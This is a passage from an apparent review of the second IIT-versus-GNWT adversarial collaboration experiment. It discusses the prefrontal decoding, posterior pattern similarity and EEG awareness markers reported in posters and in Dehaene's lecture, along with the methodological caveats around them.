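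IIT's proponents could accept a prefrontal code that generalises across tasks. They allow that prefrontal cortex may receive information from posterior areas without being part of the experience, and that some prefrontal regions may contribute an aspect of seeing a face, such as how the person evaluates it. But they predict that people would still experience faces if prefrontal cortex were inactive, and an experiment that only records brain activity can't test this. Dehaene cites a 2009 study of 15 patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex, who had more difficulty seeing masked digits than healthy people did. The patients could still see some of the digits, so the study suggests that prefrontal cortex influences what people see but doesn't show that they need it to see at all.

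The most damaging result for GNWT would be a prefrontal classifier that works on the replay but fails on seen trials in the game. Its success on the replay would show that the recordings were sensitive enough to detect a code, and its failure in the game would suggest that the code depends on the task. GNWT's proponents could still argue that pictures noticed during the game produce a weaker signal than pictures people are looking for, so the researchers would need to show that the classifier could have detected the weaker signal.

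## What the brain recordings have shown so far

*Curriculum Vitae* (Pitts, 2026) lists five posters on the second experiment from the ASSC conference in July 2025. One introduced the experiment, and the titles of the other four refer to decoding, activity and synchrony, the similarity of brain patterns, and a way to find signs of awareness on trials without a report. An EEG poster followed in 2026. All the findings below come from these posters, conference abstracts and Dehaene's lecture. Posters have little room for methods, so some questions about how the teams reached their results can't be answered until the papers are published.

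### Whether prefrontal cortex carries what a person sees

Liu, Roth and colleagues addressed GNWT's critical decoding prediction in their 2025 poster *Neural decoding of conscious vs. unconscious visual stimuli*. Using MEG, they decoded the content of the pictures from prefrontal activity between 250 and 500 milliseconds after the pictures appeared. In the same period they could also decode whether the player had seen the picture, but both effects were weak.

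The timing roughly matches GNWT's prediction. The result about content is more useful to GNWT's proponents than the result about seeing, because preparing to answer "yes" can't explain it.

How much the weak decoding matters depends on what MEG should be able to detect. Dehaene cites experiments in which researchers placed electrodes in monkeys' prefrontal cortex and showed each eye a different image, so that perception switched between the two. The animals made no reports, but many neurons tracked the image the animals were perceiving. According to his slides, the share was 60 to 90% in lateral prefrontal cortex, compared with about 20% in the first visual areas. If neurons that prefer faces sit next to neurons that prefer objects, a sensor outside the head will detect almost the same total signal for faces and objects. Decoding could therefore be weak even if the neurons encode the picture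 strongly. It could also be weak because prefrontal cortex holds very little information about the picture, and MEG alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

A weak effect also makes the other half of GNWT's prediction hard to test. Suppose a classifier is right 53% of the time on seen trials and 51% on unseen trials (invented figures), and only the first differs significantly from chance. The two-point difference between them might still be noise, so this result wouldn't show that the code disappears when the player misses the picture. To support GNWT, the researchers need to compare seen and unseen trials directly and find that decoding is reliably better on the seen ones. The protocol's Bayesian statistics can then help establish whether there is nothing to decode on unseen trials.

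Some of the prefrontal signal could come from elsewhere. Researchers can only roughly estimate which part of the brain produced the magnetic fields they measure. A strong signal from visual cortex can leak into the estimate for prefrontal cortex, where a classifier might use it to recognise a face. Eye movements can contaminate the same estimate. Liu and colleagues checked for both problems. Leaked activity should also rise and fall with its source, so leakage would be a less likely explanation if content became decodable in prefrontal cortex well after it did in visual cortex.

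Liu and colleagues describe fMRI decoding in left frontal cortex, yet conclude that fMRI decoding of content from prefrontal cortex was non-existent. Both statements could be true if the left frontal area lies outside the regions that the consortium defined as prefrontal. The frontal lobe also contains motor areas, and those on the left control the right hand, so decoding there might partly reflect button presses. If the area lies inside prefrontal cortex, the conclusion is too strong, because under the protocol, successful decoding from either a preselected region or a whole-brain search counts.

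A failure to decode content with fMRI would not be decisive, since a code that lasts a fifth of a second may barely change blood flow. But GNWT's proponents can't dismiss the method altogether, because Dehaene counts the decoding of category from prefrontal cortex among the first experiment's main successes and presents fMRI maps as part of the evidence. The pictures in that experiment were larger, stayed on the screen for at least half a second and appeared without a competing game. These differences may explain why the same method yielded less in the second experiment, though that explanation would also mean the prefrontal code is fragile.

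Liu and colleagues also found that adding prefrontal signals to posterior ones did not improve decoding. IIT's proponents had predicted this, although the prediction was not critical to their theory. The result fits the view that posterior cortex already contains everything a person sees, but GNWT would predict much the same result. A workspace that broadcasts information from visual areas holds a copy of it, which adds nothing new for a classifier. Adding weak, noisy signals can even make a classifier worse. An improvement in decoding would have been more informative, since it would have suggested that prefrontal cortex held information about the picture that posterior recordings lacked.

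### Whether posterior patterns follow the content or the task

IIT's central prediction concerns posterior cortex, where activity should depend on what a person sees and not on what they are doing. Oyarzo, Roth and colleagues tested this in another 2025 poster, *Testing integrated information theory predictions by assessing representational similarity in brain activity*. They treated the brain's response to each kind of picture in each task as a pattern of activity across many measuring points, and calculated how strongly the patterns correlated. Their measure was:

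content score = mean correlation of the same content across tasks − mean correlation of different contents within a task

A positive score, which IIT's proponents expect, means that two faces seen in different tasks produce more similar patterns than a face and an object seen in the same task. A negative score means that the task affects the pattern more than the content does.

In an example with invented numbers, the patterns for faces in the game and in the replay correlate at 0.32, and those for objects correlate at 0.28, for a mean of 0.30. The patterns for faces and objects correlate at 0.50 within the game and 0.40 within the replay, for a mean of 0.45. The content score is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15, which means the patterns depend more on the task than on the content.

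Oyarzo and colleagues found support in the MEG data for IIT's prediction about the picture's location, from about 210 to 410 milliseconds after the picture appeared, but not about its category. In the fMRI data, no cluster of neighbouring points in the brain supported the prediction.

The result for location is less impressive than it looks, because a positive score is easy to obtain. The brain processes each half of the visual field mainly in the opposite hemisphere, so pictures on opposite sides produce very different patterns, even within one task. Category is a harder test because faces and objects activate neighbouring and partly overlapping areas, which makes their patterns more alike. Category is also closer to what people ordinarily mean by the content of an experience, and IIT's proponents had named it in their central prediction.

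The content score is a strict measure, however. In the example above, suppose that a face in one task and an object in the other correlate at only 0.20. A face from the game would then resemble the replay's faces (about 0.30) more than its objects (0.20), so a classifier trained on the replay would label it correctly. Category information would carry over between the tasks even though the content score was negative. A poor score for category therefore doesn't contradict successful decoding from posterior cortex, and IIT could pass one of its tests while failing the other.

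Changing the task also affects much more brain activity than the response to a small picture. Players attend to the falling discs during the game and ignore them in the replay, and attention to an object strengthens the visual cortex's response to it. Every pattern from the game may include this extra activity, which makes the patterns for faces and objects more alike for reasons unrelated to the pictures. Recordings made close together in time also tend to share slow drifts in the signal. Researchers can reduce these effects by subtracting the average pattern for each task or by using the blank trials as a baseline. Otherwise, a negative score could reflect the discs or the equipment.

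Finding no support for a prediction is also different from finding evidence against it, because a score that is not reliably above zero may still be positive but too small to detect. The category result would count clearly against IIT only if the score were reliably negative after the researchers had removed what all the patterns in a task share, or if a Bayesian test favoured a score of zero.

The location effect lasted about 200 milliseconds, less than half as long as the pictures were on the screen. IIT claims that the substrate of an experience lasts as long as the experience, so this result would be a problem for the theory if players saw each picture for the whole time. But they may have noticed it only briefly, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

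### Which electrical signals accompany awareness

The most detailed public results come from EEG, in an analysis that is not one of the preregistered tests between the theories. Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues (2026), in *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, looked for signals that differ between seen and unseen pictures and don't depend on reporting. They began with the trials on which the game paused for a question, and found three differences:

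- **The visual awareness negativity (VAN)**, at about 220 to 270 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The voltage over the back of the head is more negative when the player sees the picture.
- **A fronto-central negativity (fcN2)**, at about 320 to 550 milliseconds, over the front and middle of the scalp. A positive voltage appears over the back of the head on both sides at the same time, which the team calls the late bilateral occipital positivity (LBOP).
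- **The P3b**, a large positive wave, at about 800 to 1,000 milliseconds.

In his lecture, Dehaene gives slightly different times, with the VAN starting at about 200 milliseconds and the second pair of signals at about 350.

GNWT's proponents had proposed the P3b as a possible signature of consciousness. In the game, it appeared 300 to 500 milliseconds after the question and long after the first signs that the player had seen the picture, which suggests that it is part of answering the question. Similarly, Pitts and others had found that when people noticed shapes irrelevant to their task, they showed a VAN but no P3b.

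Dehaene accepts this and now regards the P3b as a good marker of conscious processing, meaning what the brain does with information once it is conscious, but not of the minimal activity needed for awareness. He considered whether a distracting task in the earlier studies had delayed awareness by varying amounts, which would spread the P3b out over time until it disappeared from the average. He thought this unlikely, partly because the participants were only lightly distracted. Players of the video game are heavily distracted, so the possibility is worth reconsidering there, although the VAN would probably have been spread out as well.

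### Labelling the trials without a question

Two-thirds of the trials had no question, so Pitts and colleagues trained a classifier on the trials with questions to tell seen from unseen pictures, then used it to label the rest. When they compared the trials labelled "seen" with those labelled "unseen", they again found the VAN, the fcN2 and the LBOP, but no evidence of a P3b.

This method risks finding the differences it was trained on. Suppose someone takes a thousand recordings of noise and labels them "seen" if the voltage happens to be low at 240 milliseconds. The average "seen" recording will have a dip at 240 milliseconds, although no one saw anything. If the classifier relied on the VAN to recognise seen trials, the trials it selected would show a VAN for the same reason. The VAN's reappearance is therefore weak evidence that it accompanies awareness when participants don't report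 what they see.

Labelling errors shrink differences in signals that the classifier didn't use. If seen and unseen trials are equally common and the classifier labels a share *a* of each correctly, a true difference shrinks to (2*a* − 1) times its size. With 70% accuracy, for example, only 40% of the difference would remain. So the method can exaggerate the early signals that the classifier uses and shrink a later one that it doesn't, which is the pattern that Pitts and colleagues reported. The case for tying the P3b to the question is safer than this implies, because the P3b's late arrival on trials with questions doesn't depend on the classifier.

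Researchers could check the early signals by training the classifier only on data from before 300 milliseconds and seeing whether the later fcN2 still appears on the trials it labels. Noise that carries over from one moment to the next could still produce some false difference, but much less than when the same data are used both to label the trials and to look for the fcN2. Researchers can also measure how often the classifier's labels are right by keeping some of the trials with questions out of its training and testing it on those.

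### One stage or two

Pitts and colleagues suggest that the VAN may not be enough for awareness, and that a second stage of processing, which the fcN2 and LBOP reflect, may also be necessary. A 2025 poster by Nicolacoudis and colleagues, *Two, not one, electrophysiological correlates of consciousness*, offers support from another inattentional blindness experiment without reports. Pitts and Mudrik took part in both projects, so this support does not come from an independent group.

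A difference between seen and unseen trials can't by itself show that the second stage is necessary for awareness. If awareness begins with the VAN, the later signals might be effects of awareness, and they would still appear whenever people see the picture. The best evidence that the second stage is necessary would be trials with a normal VAN but no later signals, in which the player reports seeing nothing.

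The main alternative is that the VAN marks awareness and the second stage comes after it. A 2021 article by Dembski, Koch and Pitts calls a negativity of this kind "a physiological correlate of sensory consciousness". Koch is a proponent of IIT, and an early signal from the back of the head fits IIT because the theory places experience there. On this view, the second stage might involve holding the picture in memory in case a question follows, which players may do even on trials without one. A third possibility is that the VAN reflects the extra attention a noticed picture receives, and that awareness begins only with the later signals.

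GNWT is compatible with more than one of these readings. The second stage falls in the period when the theory's proponents had predicted a prefrontal difference. Dehaene links this stage to prefrontal cortex by citing a 2021 study in which Dellert and colleagues recorded EEG and fMRI at the same time. When people were aware of faces irrelevant to their task, prefrontal cortex was weakly active and a weak fcN2 appeared together with the LBOP. He asks whether the fcN2 might mark that activity. But the jump that he counted as ignition in the masking experiment by Cohen and colleagues came earlier, at about the time of the VAN. If either stage can count as ignition, the EEG results can't be strong evidence against the theory.

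The position of a signal on the scalp is also a poor guide to its source. One patch of active cortex can produce a negative voltage on one side of the head and a positive voltage on the other, so the fcN2 and the LBOP might come from the same activity, which need not be in prefrontal cortex. The team's simultaneous MEG recordings could help locate it.

Dehaene and three colleagues, including Pitts, have proposed another marker of awareness to replace the P3b. They reanalysed three earlier inattentional blindness experiments by training a classifier on brain activity at one moment and testing it at others. If the classifier still works a little later, the pattern of activity has stayed stable. They found a series of briefly stable patterns, starting after 200 milliseconds, whenever participants were aware of the pictures, even without a P3b. Those experiments compared whole phases of a session,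 whereas the video game would allow the same test on individual seen and unseen trials.

In his lecture, Dehaene discusses the second experiment's design and EEG signals, but not the posters on decoding or posterior patterns. IIT's proponents appear to have published no response to any of the experiment's results by early December 2026.

### Predictions without a public result

No public abstract, preprint or article includes results for the protocol's predictions about the strength of prefrontal activity, synchrony between regions, or activity before the picture appears. The fcN2 can't be used as a measure of prefrontal activity because its source is uncertain.

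Cui, Ekman and colleagues presented a poster called *Brain activity and synchronization in conscious perception* in July 2025, but its findings have not appeared in a preprint or an article.

Synchrony is the most important gap, because it is one of GNWT's critical tests and IIT did worst on it in the first experiment. According to Dehaene, the face area's links with prefrontal cortex strengthened briefly in that experiment when people saw a face, but the object area's links strengthened little when they saw an object. The video game can show whether this strengthening depends on awareness, and it gives IIT's proponents a second chance to find synchrony with early visual cortex.
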